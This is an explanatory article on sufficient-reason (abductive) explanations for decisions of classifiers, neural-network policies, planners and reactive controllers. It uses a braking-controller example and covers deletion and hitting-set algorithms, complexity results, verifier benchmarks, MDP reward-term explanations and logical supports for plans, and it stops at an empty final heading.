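# Sufficient-reason explanations for decisions of AI planners and controllers

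## What is a sufficient reason for a decision?

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of inputs or facts which, held at their actual values, guarantees the decision whatever the remaining inputs are. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation. Computer scientists compute such sets to explain programs that nobody can understand by reading them, especially trained neural networks. For example, a program might refuse a loan based on forty numbers about the applicant. If three of those numbers form a sufficient reason, the program refuses every applicant with the same three, whatever the other thirty-seven are. Researchers developed the idea for classifiers, which are programs that sort a case into one of a few classes, and in 2023 began to apply it to programs that choose one action after another.

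### Programs that act

A planner is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, using a model of what actions do. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, describe the world at a given moment by a state, which assigns a value to every variable in the model, such as where the driver is or whether she has cash. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and an effect, which gives some variables new values. A planner can search for a complete list of actions before anyone carries out the first. It can also use a policy, a function that takes the current state and returns one action, and build the list step by step by applying the policy in each new state. Selvey and colleagues study policies that are neural networks.

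A controller keeps reading inputs and answering with outputs, often with no planned end, and computer scientists therefore class it as a reactive system. The record of inputs and outputs at each step of a run is a trace. In a preprint of October 2026, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, model a controller as a Mealy machine: a finite set of internal states, with a rule that fixes the next internal state and the outputs from the present internal state and the present inputs. The rule leaves nothing to chance, so the inputs of a run settle its entire trace. (A "state" of this kind is the controller's memory. A planner's state is a description of the world, and the two are easy to confuse.)

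A very small controller is enough to show all the basic definitions at work. It sits in a car and reads three inputs, each true or false: there is an obstacle, the road is wet, the car is fast. It brakes if there is an obstacle, or if the road is wet and the car is fast:

brake = obstacle ∨ (wet ∧ fast)

The car's controller has no memory, so its decision depends only on the present inputs. The car brakes in five of the eight possible combinations of inputs, namely the four with an obstacle and the one where the road ahead is clear but wet and the car is moving fast.

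### The guarantee

Suppose the three inputs, "obstacle", "wet" and "fast", are all true, and the car brakes. If "obstacle" stays true, the car brakes under all four combinations of the other two inputs, so {obstacle} is a sufficient reason. The set {wet} is not, because a slow car on a wet road with no obstacle doesn't brake. Adding "fast" gives {wet, fast}, which guarantees braking with or without an obstacle.

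In general, let f be the function from inputs to decisions, v the actual input, and E a set of input positions. On the definition that Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, use for a single decision, E is a sufficient reason for f(v) if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then f(x) = f(v).

E is a sufficient reason for a decision if every case that agrees with the actual one on E gets the same decision. A single case that agrees on E but gets a different decision shows that E is not sufficient, and a solver can search for such a case. If the solver proves that none exists, E is a sufficient reason.

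A sufficient reason can include features that are false, because the definition requires agreement with the features' actual values. For example, a slow car on a wet road with nothing ahead does not brake. A sufficient reason for this decision is {obstacle, fast}, with both features false. Wetness is not part of this reason, because a slow car with a clear road ahead does not brake on any surface.

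Any superset of a sufficient reason is also sufficient, a property known as monotonicity. Every case that agrees with v on the larger set also agrees with v on the smaller one, so if all cases that agree on the smaller set lead to braking, those that agree on the larger set do too. The full input is always sufficient because the only case that agrees with v everywhere is v itself, so every decision has at least one sufficient reason. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the function gives the same decision on every input.

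### Minimal, minimum and contrastive

The full input is, as Selvey and colleagues remark of the complete initial state, hardly a useful explanation. What people want is a minimal sufficient reason, one from which nothing can go without loss of the guarantee. With all three inputs true, the braking controller offers eight candidate sets:

| Inputs held at true | A case that escapes braking | Verdict |
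|---|---|---|
| none | no obstacle, dry, slow | not sufficient |
| wet | no obstacle, wet, slow | not sufficient |
| fast | no obstacle, dry, fast | not sufficient |
| obstacle | none | minimal and minimum |
| wet, fast | none | minimal |
| obstacle, wet | none | sufficient, not minimal |
| obstacle, fast | none | sufficient, not minimal |
| obstacle, wet, fast | none | sufficient, not minimal |

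To check that E is minimal, it is enough to try removing each input on its own. If a smaller part of E were sufficient, then removing any single input outside that part would also leave a sufficient set, by monotonicity (adding inputs to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient). Programs that compute minimal reasons therefore go through the inputs once, dropping each one whose removal leaves the remaining set sufficient.

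Minimality affects what a reader can infer from an explanation. Someone given {obstacle, wet} will assume that the wet road contributed to the decision, even though the obstacle alone guarantees braking. Selvey and colleagues make a similar point about policies. A variable that looks irrelevant should raise questions about the policy if the explanation is minimal, but is no surprise if it isn't. However, an input can belong to a minimal reason without being necessary for the decision. Both inputs in {wet, fast} are needed for that set to guarantee braking, yet the car would still have braked on a dry road because of the obstacle. An input is necessary only if it appears in every minimal reason, and here none does.

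A minimum sufficient reason has the fewest elements of any sufficient reason. Every minimum reason is minimal, but a minimal reason need not be minimum. For example, {wet, fast} is minimal because neither element can be dropped, but it is not minimum because {obstacle} is smaller. A decision can also have more than one minimum reason. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives a model with two integer inputs that outputs 1 exactly when at least one input is positive. On the input (3, 2), either number alone is sufficient for the output, so there are two minimum reasons, each with one element.

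The spread is wider on realistic functions. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes. They found 30 minimal reasons for its decision on one correctly classified Republican, and the shortest two had nine votes each. Across all its possible decisions, the classifier had 506 minimal reasons, each with between nine and thirteen votes. So even the shortest explanation fixes more than half of the input, and a tool that prints a single minimal reason may be choosing from dozens.

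A contrastive explanation identifies what would have to change for the decision to come out differently. Bassan and colleagues define it as a set of inputs whose alteration can change the decision while all the others stay fixed. When all three inputs of the braking controller are true, changing only "obstacle" leaves the decision the same, since the car is still fast on a wet road. Changing only "wet" and "fast" also leaves it the same, because the obstacle is still there. The smallest contrastive sets are {obstacle, wet} and {obstacle, fast}. Both are also sufficient reasons, though not minimal ones, so the two notions are easy to confuse. Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive set.

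Frenkel and Rutman Moshe use "contrastive explanation" in yet another sense, to mean the altered case itself. For them, "no obstacle, dry, fast" would be a contrastive explanation of the braking. A contrastive explanation is minimal if it is as close as possible to the actual case on some measure of distance. If the distance is the number of changed inputs, "no obstacle, dry, fast" is minimal, because it changes two inputs and no contrastive explanation changes fewer.

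### From prime implicants to classifiers

The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1950s, the philosopher W. V. Quine and the engineer Edward McCluskey looked for short ways to write logical formulas, which they built from prime implicants. An implicant of a formula is a combination of facts, joined by "and", that makes the formula true. It is prime if it stops being an implicant when any one fact is removed. The formula for braking has two prime implicants, "obstacle" and "wet and fast", which are the two minimal reasons found above.

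The minimal reasons match the prime implicants exactly only because all three inputs were true. A prime implicant of the formula is a reason only if it is also true of the case at hand. On a dry road with an obstacle ahead, "wet and fast" is still a prime implicant of braking, but it is not a reason for the decision because the road is not wet. The only minimal reason is {obstacle}.

Shih and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers under the name "PI-explanations". They compiled a probabilistic classifier, a Bayesian network, into a decision diagram that gives the same output on every input, and read the prime implicants off the diagram. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues objected to this growth and to the method's restriction to one family of classifiers. Their method encodes the model as a set of constraints and queries a general-purpose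 solver instead of compiling the model, which made it possible to explain neural networks. They called the results abductive explanations, after abduction, which is inference from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it.

The name "sufficient reason" comes into this line of work with Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. They added a vocabulary around it. The complete reason is the disjunction of all the minimal ones, which for the car with all three inputs true is the braking rule itself. And they allow the plain statement that a decision was made "because" of some facts only where those facts are the sole minimal reason. By that standard one may say that the car on the dry road braked because of the obstacle. Of the car with all three inputs true one may not, since {wet, fast} would have done as well. (Whether the obstacle was the cause of the braking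 is a further question, on which the literature on causality has its own definitions.)

Authors differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal. Darwiche and Hirth define it as minimal. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for a software library that explains classifiers, also reserves the term for minimal sets and calls any set that guarantees the decision an abductive explanation. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe call any such set a sufficient reason and add "minimal" when they mean a minimal one, which agrees with the definition given at the start.

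### Guarantees and importance scores

Most explanation tools in everyday use instead return a score for each input. Two of the best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME samples cases close to the actual one and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on them. SHAP builds on Shapley values from game theory, which we can calculate by hand for the braking controller. We assume each unknown input is equally likely to be true or false, and reveal the three inputs one at a time. An input's score is how much revealing it raises the probability of braking, averaged over all six orders. The obstacle scores 5/24, and wet and fast score 2/24 each. This ranking is sensible, but the scores come with no threshold, and a reader who has only these numbers cannot tell that wet and fast together force the car to brake while either alone does not.

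Anchors are closer in form to sufficient reasons. An anchor is a set of inputs that makes the same decision highly likely when the other inputs vary according to some distribution. Shih and colleagues point out that for a PI-explanation this probability is always 1. Suppose that 98 per cent of cars on the road are fast and half of all cases have an obstacle, independently of speed. Then {wet} preserves the decision to brake in 99 per cent of cases and would count as an excellent anchor. It is not a sufficient reason, because the remaining one per cent are slow cars on a clear wet road, which do not brake.

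Darwiche and Hirth regard the output of LIME and of anchors as approximations to sufficient reasons, which can include too few conditions or too many. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva call an explanation optimistic if it is a strict subset of a minimal reason, as {wet} is, and pessimistic if it strictly contains one, as {obstacle, wet} does. Optimistic explanations seem more dangerous to rely on, since the decision may differ even when the stated conditions hold. However, the heuristic tools can treat the classifier as a black box and need only its outputs, while a guarantee over all inputs requires an exact description of the function in a form that a solver can handle.

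### Requirements that unfold over time

So far the thing to explain has been a single output. For a controller it is often whether a whole run meets a temporal specification, a requirement such as "every request is eventually granted". The usual language for these is linear temporal logic, LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs. It adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators that speak about later steps of a trace. Give the car one more reading, "stopped", and consider a run of four steps:

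| Step | True at this step |
|---|---|
| 0 | fast |
| 1 | obstacle, fast, brake |
| 2 | obstacle, brake |
| 3 | stopped |

- **Next** looks one step ahead. "Next brake" is true at step 0, because the car brakes at step 1.
- **Always** covers the present step and all later ones. "Always, if obstacle then brake" is true of this run.
- **Eventually** asks for at least one step, now or later. "Eventually stopped" is true at step 0, thanks to step 3.
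- **Until** joins two conditions: the second must come true at some step, and the first must hold at every step before that. "Brake until stopped" is true at step 1 and false at step 0, where the car is neither braking nor at a standstill.

Next and until are the basic pair. "Eventually p" abbreviates "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never eventually holds.

Pnueli's logic assumes infinite traces, but plans end, and *Time to Reason* (2026) names planning and process mining as fields where finite traces are the more natural choice. The finite-trace variant is LTLf, which *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits to De Giacomo and Vardi in 2013. It has the same operators, but some formulas change meaning because the trace ends. "Next" requires a next step to exist, so "next brake" and "next not brake" are both false at step 3, the last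 step. A companion operator, weak next, is always true at the last step, whatever formula it is applied to. "Always eventually brake" means that the car brakes infinitely often on an infinite trace, whereas on a finite trace it means that the car brakes at the last step.

When the input is a trace, a reason consists of events, each giving the value of one proposition at one time step. In the four-step run above, the single event "obstacle at step 1" is a sufficient reason for the requirement "eventually brake", because the car brakes at step 1 in any four-step run with an obstacle at that step. "Obstacle at step 2" is another sufficient reason, and both are minimum.

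## How is a minimal reason for a single decision computed?

Anyone can check a proposed reason for the braking controller by trying all eight combinations of its inputs. A policy with forty true-or-false inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and one with real-valued inputs has infinitely many. Programs that compute reasons therefore use a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints and can also prove that none exist.

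### The consistency test

The constraints describe the policy, hold every input in the proposed reason at its actual value, and require a decision other than the actual one. Any solution is a counterexample, so the reason is not sufficient. If there is no solution, it is. For the car and the proposed reason {wet}, the constraints are

brake ↔ obstacle ∨ (wet ∧ fast), wet = true, brake = false

and the solver returns "no obstacle, slow". If we add "fast = true", the car has to brake and must not brake, so no solution remains. A counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the policy on it. "No solution" is harder to confirm, though some solvers write a proof log for the purpose.

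Random sampling cannot replace this test because it can miss the rare cases in which the decision changes. In the earlier anchor example, {wet} preserves the decision to brake in 99 per cent of cases. If fifty wet-road cases were sampled at random, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that the decision was to brake in all of them, and {wet} would then wrongly pass. PyXAI offers a sampling check that uses fifty samples by default, and according to its documentation, the answer may be wrong.

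Neural networks need many more constraints. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, which is a linear equation, and then often applies ReLU, the function max(0, x). ReLU outputs x when x is at least 0 and outputs 0 when x is negative. Both cases are linear, so once we choose a case for every neuron, the remaining constraints are linear and easy to solve. But 20 neurons allow about a million combinations of cases, and 100 neurons allow about 10³⁰.

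Verifiers, the solvers built for neural networks, avoid most of these combinations by computing bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a toy network with three inputs between 0 and 1. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it chooses class 2. To check whether the last two inputs are a sufficient reason, the verifier holds them at 1, lets the first range from 0 to 1, and computes the range of values each neuron can take. For example, a hidden neuron that adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third lies between 3 and 5. In the output layer, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the network chooses class 2 whatever the first input is, and the last two inputs are a sufficient reason.

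If the ranges had overlapped, the question would have remained open, because the bounds can be wider than the range of values the network actually takes. In that case, the verifier picks a neuron and treats its two ReLU cases as separate subproblems, each with tighter bounds (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2025). It keeps splitting until it has settled every subproblem, found a counterexample or run out of time.

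### Dropping inputs one at a time

The standard way to get from this test to a minimal reason is the deletion algorithm. The version that Bassan and colleagues gave in 2023 has five lines:

1. Let E be the set of all inputs.
2. For each input i, in some order:
3. if the consistency test on E without i has no solution,
4. remove i from E.
5. Return E.

Line 1 starts with a set E that is certain to be sufficient. The user chooses the order in line 2. Line 3 checks whether the decision still follows when i is free. If it does, line 4 frees i permanently. If the solver finds a counterexample, i stays in E. E is sufficient throughout, so a run stopped early still returns a sufficient reason, though perhaps not a minimal one.

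Here are two runs on the car, with all three inputs true:

| Order | Input tried | Set tested | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle first | obstacle | {wet, fast} | none | drop |
| | wet | {fast} | no obstacle, dry, fast | keep |
| | fast | {wet} | no obstacle, wet, slow | keep |
| obstacle last | wet | {obstacle, fast} | none | drop |
| | fast | {obstacle} | none | drop |
| | obstacle | { } | no obstacle, dry, slow | keep |

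The upper run returns {wet, fast} and the lower run returns {obstacle}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with "obstacle" give {wet, fast} and the other four give {obstacle}.

One pass is enough, because the algorithm never has to recheck an input it has kept. In the upper run, the case "no obstacle, dry, fast" showed that the algorithm could not remove "wet". Later removals only shrink E, so by monotonicity the same counterexample still rules out removing "wet" at the end. Every input in the final set has such a counterexample, so the set is minimal.

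The order matters a lot on larger models. De Palma and colleagues ran the same algorithm on a small network that recognises traffic signs, and the reasons averaged 737 elements with the order used by an earlier tool, VeriX, and 352 with their own. The usual advice is to start with the inputs that seem least important. For the car, the Shapley scores put "obstacle" last and so lead to the shorter reason. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAME* that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

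The algorithm needs one test per input, or 784 tests for a small greyscale picture. Running them all at once and dropping every input that passes is unsound, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out. In the car example, braking is still guaranteed after dropping any one of the three inputs, but not after dropping all three. Parallel tests can, however, safely identify inputs to keep. If changing one input while the others stay fixed alters the decision, that input belongs to every sufficient reason.

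To reduce the number of tests, VeriX+, the successor of VeriX, tries to free a whole block of inputs together and halves the block when the test fails. This gives the same result as deleting inputs one by one in the same order, and it is faster when the reason is small. On the largest digit-recognising network that De Palma and colleagues tried, where reasons covered more than half the picture, halving took longer than testing pixels one by one (9,165 seconds against 7,980).

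### Contrastive sets and minimum reasons

Deletion finds a minimum reason only if it happens to try the inputs in the right order. To find one reliably, programs use contrastive sets, which are sets of inputs that can be altered to change the decision. The sufficient reasons are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, meaning the sets that share at least one input with every contrastive set. If a set E shares no input with some contrastive set, altering that contrastive set can change the decision while E stays fixed, so E is not sufficient. Conversely, if E is not sufficient, some counterexample agrees with the actual case on E, and the inputs it alters form a contrastive set that shares no input with E.

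It follows that the minimal reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. The reverse also holds, and researchers call this relation hitting-set duality. The car's minimal contrastive sets are {obstacle, wet} and {obstacle, fast}. "Obstacle" alone hits both, and a hitting set without it must contain both "wet" and "fast". The two minimal reasons are therefore {obstacle} and {wet, fast}. Conversely, a set that hits both of these reasons must contain "obstacle" and either "wet" or "fast", which gives back the contrastive sets.

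A program can use this without listing all the contrastive sets in advance. It keeps a list of those found so far, computes a smallest hitting set of the list, and runs the consistency test on it. If the test fails, the counterexample supplies a new contrastive set for the list. On the car:

- The list is empty, so the smallest hitting set is empty too. The solver returns "no obstacle, dry, slow". Making the car fast again still leaves it not braking, so the program can shrink the altered set to {obstacle, wet}.
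- Either "obstacle" or "wet" hits this set. Say the program picks {wet}. The solver returns "no obstacle, wet, slow", which adds {obstacle, fast}.
- Now {obstacle} is the only smallest hitting set. The test has no solution, and the program stops.

{obstacle} is a minimum reason because every sufficient reason must hit every set on the list, and no smaller set does. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but Bassan and colleagues note that one can be found in practice with MaxSAT or MILP solvers. MaxSAT solvers satisfy as many true-or-false constraints as possible. MILP solvers optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the worst case, the list can still grow exponentially before the loop ends.

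### Decision trees, forests and neural networks

The time needed to compute a minimal reason depends on the kind of policy. A decision tree tests one input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. Checking a reason doesn't require a solver. An algorithm can go through the leaves with a different decision and see whether the path to any of them is compatible with the fixed inputs. If none is, the reason is sufficient. The check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so deletion finds a minimal reason in polynomial time.

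A minimum reason is harder to find, even for trees. Suppose the car's tree tests "obstacle", then "wet", then "fast", and two of its leaves are labelled "do not brake". When all three inputs are true, the car brakes. The path to one of those leaves differs from this case on "obstacle" and "wet", and the path to the other differs on "obstacle" and "fast". A set of inputs is a sufficient reason for braking if it includes at least one differing input from each path, so finding a minimum reason is a hitting-set problem with at most one set per leaf.

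Trees can encode hard instances of that problem. One example uses a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and the task of finding the fewest points that touch every line. Deciding whether a given number of points is enough is a well-known NP-complete problem. Each point and each line has its own input, and all inputs are true in the actual case. The tree checks the line inputs in turn. If one is false, it checks the inputs of that line's two end points, and the decision changes only if both are false. A reason must therefore contain, for every line, either the line's input or the input of one of its end points. Replacing a line's input with that of one of its end points always gives another reason that is no larger, so the smallest reason has exactly as many inputs as the smallest set of points touching every line.

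For neural networks, even checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is hard, since deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Computing a minimal reason takes one such check per input. Deciding whether a reason with at most B inputs exists is harder still, because some set of that size must keep the decision the same for all values of the remaining inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, place this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of verifier queries is enough to solve it.

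| | Check a given set | Find a minimal reason | Find a minimum reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | linear in the size of the tree | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Neural network | one verifier query (NP-complete to find a counterexample) | one query per input | Σ₂ᵖ-hard, exponentially many queries in the worst case |

Random forests decide by a vote among many trees. Some trees can give a different answer without changing the result of the vote, so checking the leaves of each tree separately is no longer enough. PyXAI writes the forest and the instance as true-or-false constraints that contradict each other and passes them to Muser, a program that extracts a minimal contradictory subset. For minimum reasons, it uses another solver, Optux. On a forest of three trees with four inputs, where only the second input is true, Muser returns the reason that the first and third are false, while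 Optux returns only that the fourth is false. On a forest of 100 trees trained on criminal records, PyXAI's developers got a minimal reason easily but switched off the search for a minimum one because Optux has no time limit.

Researchers use a wider range of tools for neural networks. VeriX+ uses Marabou, an exact verifier that runs only on CPUs. De Palma and colleagues use OVAL, which splits neurons into cases and computes bounds on a GPU with α-β-CROWN. They also use the MILP solver Gurobi on small networks.

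The structure of some networks makes minimum reasons quick to compute. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results. Freeing an input can then reduce the decision's margin by at most a fixed amount, whatever values the other inputs take. The program sorts the inputs by that amount and frees them from the smallest upwards while the total stays within the margin. Refaeli and colleagues say this takes a linear number of queries, whereas *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) claims a logarithmic number.

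Refaeli and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears once the small networks can take several inputs each, even if the number per network is capped. They instead use a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which a freed input shared by two networks can have a different value in each. Suppose one network scores −2 and the other 3 when the shared input is 0, and the scores swap when it is 1. The true total is always 1, but the stricter test also includes the case where both score −2, for a total of −4, so the set fails. Any set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest set that passes may be larger than a true minimum reason.

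### Neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on neural networks guarantees the decision only when each input outside the reason stays within some small ε of its original value, rather than for every value it could take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* sets ε to 0.01 for two of its three networks and to 0.001 for the third, which is less robust. For an image, the guarantee covers faint noise on the remaining pixels but not painting them black.

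That paper uses abstraction and refinement. The program merges neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question and covers the error with an interval, which leaves a much smaller network whose outputs are ranges. If a set of pixels guarantees the decision on the small network, it does so on the original too. If the test fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes there as well, the pixel being tested has to stay. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the program restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at each refinement. If every query gets a definite answer, the result is the same minimal reason that plain deletion would find.

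The main benchmarks are MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Average times per picture, against the slower method that each group used for comparison, were:

| Work | Network | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues (2025) | MNIST, 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 122 s | 208 s |
| | CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers, then 128 and 64 neurons | 1,181 s | 1,838 s |
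| | GTSRB, 2 convolutional layers, then 128 neurons | 10,235 s | 23,504 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | GTSRB, 100 ReLUs | 30 s | 688 s |
| | MNIST, about 230,000 ReLUs | 4,447 s | 7,980 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | GTSRB, convolutional | 138 s | 185 s |

The groups used different values of ε and different machines, so the times are comparable only within a row. Faster heuristics exist, but their explanations seldom meet the guarantee. Anchors took about a second or less per picture in the 2025 experiments, but only 25 per cent of its explanations on MNIST, 17 per cent on GTSRB and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 were sufficient even within ε.

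On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues gave the verifier 60 seconds per query, and with plain deletion it never found a counterexample. The average MNIST reason contained 452 pixels, all kept because the verifier could not show that they were free to vary. These reasons were sufficient, but they may have been far from minimal. To make counterexamples easier to find, De Palma and colleagues also let undecided pixels vary in later tests. The resulting reasons averaged about 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 remained undecided. Even the 207 may not be indispensable, since their counterexamples may also change undecided pixels. Minimality is therefore relative to what the verifier could settle, and the averages come from only three images.

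Boumazouza and colleagues found a sound way to free many pixels together. They propagate bounds through the network once to get a limit on how far each pixel can push the decision towards another class. If the limits for a batch add up to less than the margin, the whole batch can be freed. On the GTSRB network in the table, this step alone took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels, fewer than the 338 that VeriX+ kept after 185 seconds. Proving minimality with the exact verifier brought the total time to 138 seconds. On another GTSRB network, however, their reasons were larger than those of VeriX+ (333 pixels against 313).

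Other work keeps one-by-one deletion but speeds up the tests. Successive tests differ only in which inputs they fix, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also notes, so a verifier can reuse work from earlier tests. De Palma and colleagues reuse the case splits of the previous test. This cut the time on the 100-ReLU traffic-sign network from 477 to 275 seconds, and starting each search for counterexamples from the previous result cut it to 55 seconds. Reusing splits did not help on their larger networks.

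All these timings are for image classifiers, where finding a reason may take hundreds of tests. A policy with a dozen sensor inputs needs only a dozen tests, and the limit is then how large a network the verifier can handle in one query. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* states that such queries do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

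## What counts as a reason when a planner works from a model and goals?

The car in the earlier examples brakes because of what its three sensors read, so a reason for braking is a set of readings. A planner that works from a model can also use the rewards for different outcomes, the rules that describe what actions do, and the requirements its users have set. Any of these can be part of a reason. Defining a reason then requires choosing which parts of the model stay fixed and which may vary, and researchers have chosen differently.

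### Reward terms that prove an action best

In many planning problems, actions have uncertain effects. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a problem by listing the states and actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward for each action in each state. The best action has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, write an action's full value as a sum of terms. In a factored MDP, several variables describe the state, and the reward is the sum of several reward variables, for example one for each degree requirement a student can complete. Each possible value r of a reward variable gives one term, λr, where λ is the expected (discounted) number of times the planner will collect that reward.

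A set of terms is sufficient if the action still beats every alternative when all the other rewards fall to their floors. Let mᵢ be the lowest value that the reward variable in term i can take, and let Q(a) be the expected total from taking some other action a now and the best actions afterwards. The condition is

Σ λᵢrᵢ over the terms kept + Σ λᵢmᵢ over the rest > Q(a), for every other action a.

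Khan and colleagues call the sufficient set with the fewest terms "minimal", but it is a minimum reason.

Suppose an action has terms worth 40, 25 and 5, each with a floor of 0, and the best alternative is worth 60. The first term alone guarantees only 40. The first two guarantee 65, so the action is best even if the third contributes nothing. No other pair reaches 60, so the explanation consists of these two terms. If the best alternative were worth 38, the first term would be enough, and if it were worth 66, the explanation would need all three. Floors below 0 also make explanations longer. If the 5 came from one expected visit and that reward could fall to −10, the first two terms would guarantee only 55, and the explanation would need the third too.

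The program first computes how much keeping each term raises the bound, which is λᵢ(rᵢ − mᵢ). It then adds terms in decreasing order of this amount until the bound passes the best alternative. This gives the fewest terms because the contributions are additive, which is also why minimum reasons are quick to compute for neural additive models. The slowest step is computing the visit frequencies, which takes time cubic in the number of states unless the program can group states that behave alike.

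The floors apply only to the chosen action, while the alternatives keep their actual values. The guarantee holds if the omitted rewards fall, since the alternatives can only lose from that too, but it can fail if they rise. Suppose the third reward is worth 5 points, and the chosen action collects it once while the alternative collects it twice, for 10 of its 60 points. If a designer raised that reward to 20, the chosen action would be worth 85 and the alternative 90, so the decision would change even though both terms in the explanation stayed the same.

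Khan and colleagues tried the method on two models. One recommends pairs of elective courses to students and has 117.4 million states, with probabilities taken from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. An explanation could have up to four terms, but 134 of the 182 starting states needed only one and 48 needed two. The second model prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Its explanations could have up to 19 terms, and 382 random starting states needed between two and six. In the course model, closer decisions needed more terms. The second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent of the best where one term was enough, and 81 per cent where two were needed. Once the best policy had been computed, an explanation took about one second for courses and four for handwashing.

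Users don't see the terms. They read, for example, that a pair of courses will probably lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The sentence leaves out the rewards, the floors and the values of the alternatives, so a student cannot redo the proof from it. Thirty-seven students each rated three generated explanations and two written by human advisers. They said they understood 59 per cent of the generated ones without further information, and in 69 per cent of cases they wanted to know more, often about interests and career plans that the model ignores. In 26 cases a student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in nine of these the explanation changed the student's mind. When asked what was most convincing, 11 per cent of the students chose the generated explanations alone, 32 per cent the advisers' alone, and 57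 per cent the two together.

### Formulae that entail a fact about a plan

When the effects of actions are certain, logic can describe the whole model. Vasileiou (2025), in *Explainable Decision-Making*, represents the planner's model as a knowledge base, a set of logical formulae. A support for a statement is a subset of the knowledge base that entails it, and the support is minimal if no proper subset of it entails the statement. The knowledge base {a, b, a → c, a ∧ b → c}, for example, contains two minimal supports for c. One is {a, a → c}. The other, {a, b, a ∧ b → c}, is larger but still minimal, because removing any formula leaves a set that does not entail c.

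The consistency test and the deletion algorithm both carry over, with formulae in place of inputs.

For planning, every fact and every action gets a true-or-false variable at each time step. One of Vasileiou's examples is a generator with two actions. Switching it on requires fuel, uses the fuel up and sets the generator running. Switching it off requires that it is running, and makes it true that the generator has run, which is the goal. The shortest plan is to switch it on and then off. Why is there no plan with a single action? Four formulae are enough to show this:

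- The generator has not run at step 0.
- It is not running at step 0.
- If "has run" is false at step 0 and true at step 1, the planner switched the generator off at step 0.
- Switching it off at step 0 requires that it is running at step 0.

Together they entail that the goal is false at step 1. If any one of them is removed, the solver finds an assignment in which the goal is true at that step. If we drop the third, for instance, "has run" can become true without any action. Fuel doesn't appear because it has nothing to do with why one action is too few.

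Vasileiou uses supports mainly to correct a particular user's picture of the problem. The user also has a knowledge base, and the explanation must make the statement follow from it. A user who already accepts a needs only a → c, while one who believes that b is false would have to give up that belief before the longer support could help. The program starts with an empty explanation and adds formulae that the user lacks, always trying the smallest set next. Size can be measured by the number of formulae, the number that are new to the user, or their total length. In the worst case the program has to try exponentially many sets, and Vasileiou later uses hitting sets to speed this up.

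This search relies on the assumptions that the planner's model is correct and complete and that its information about the user's beliefs is accurate. If that information is wrong, the explanation can leave out the formula the user needs.

In the thesis, a user who doesn't know about switching the generator off gets four rules about it: its precondition, its effect, the rule that nothing else makes "has run" true, and the rule that the two actions cannot happen at once. The first and third rules are enough to rule out a one-step plan, because the user already accepts the two facts about step 0.

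Vasileiou applies a weaker test to the claim that a plan works, counting the plan as valid if at least one assignment allowed by the knowledge base makes its actions and the goal true. Removing formulae can only allow more assignments, so even the empty set passes. A minimal support for validity would therefore be empty and explain nothing. The test does help find which of the user's beliefs block the plan. But a sufficient reason can guarantee only statements that hold in every allowed assignment, such as the claim that no shorter plan exists.

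### Events that show what an alternative would have broken

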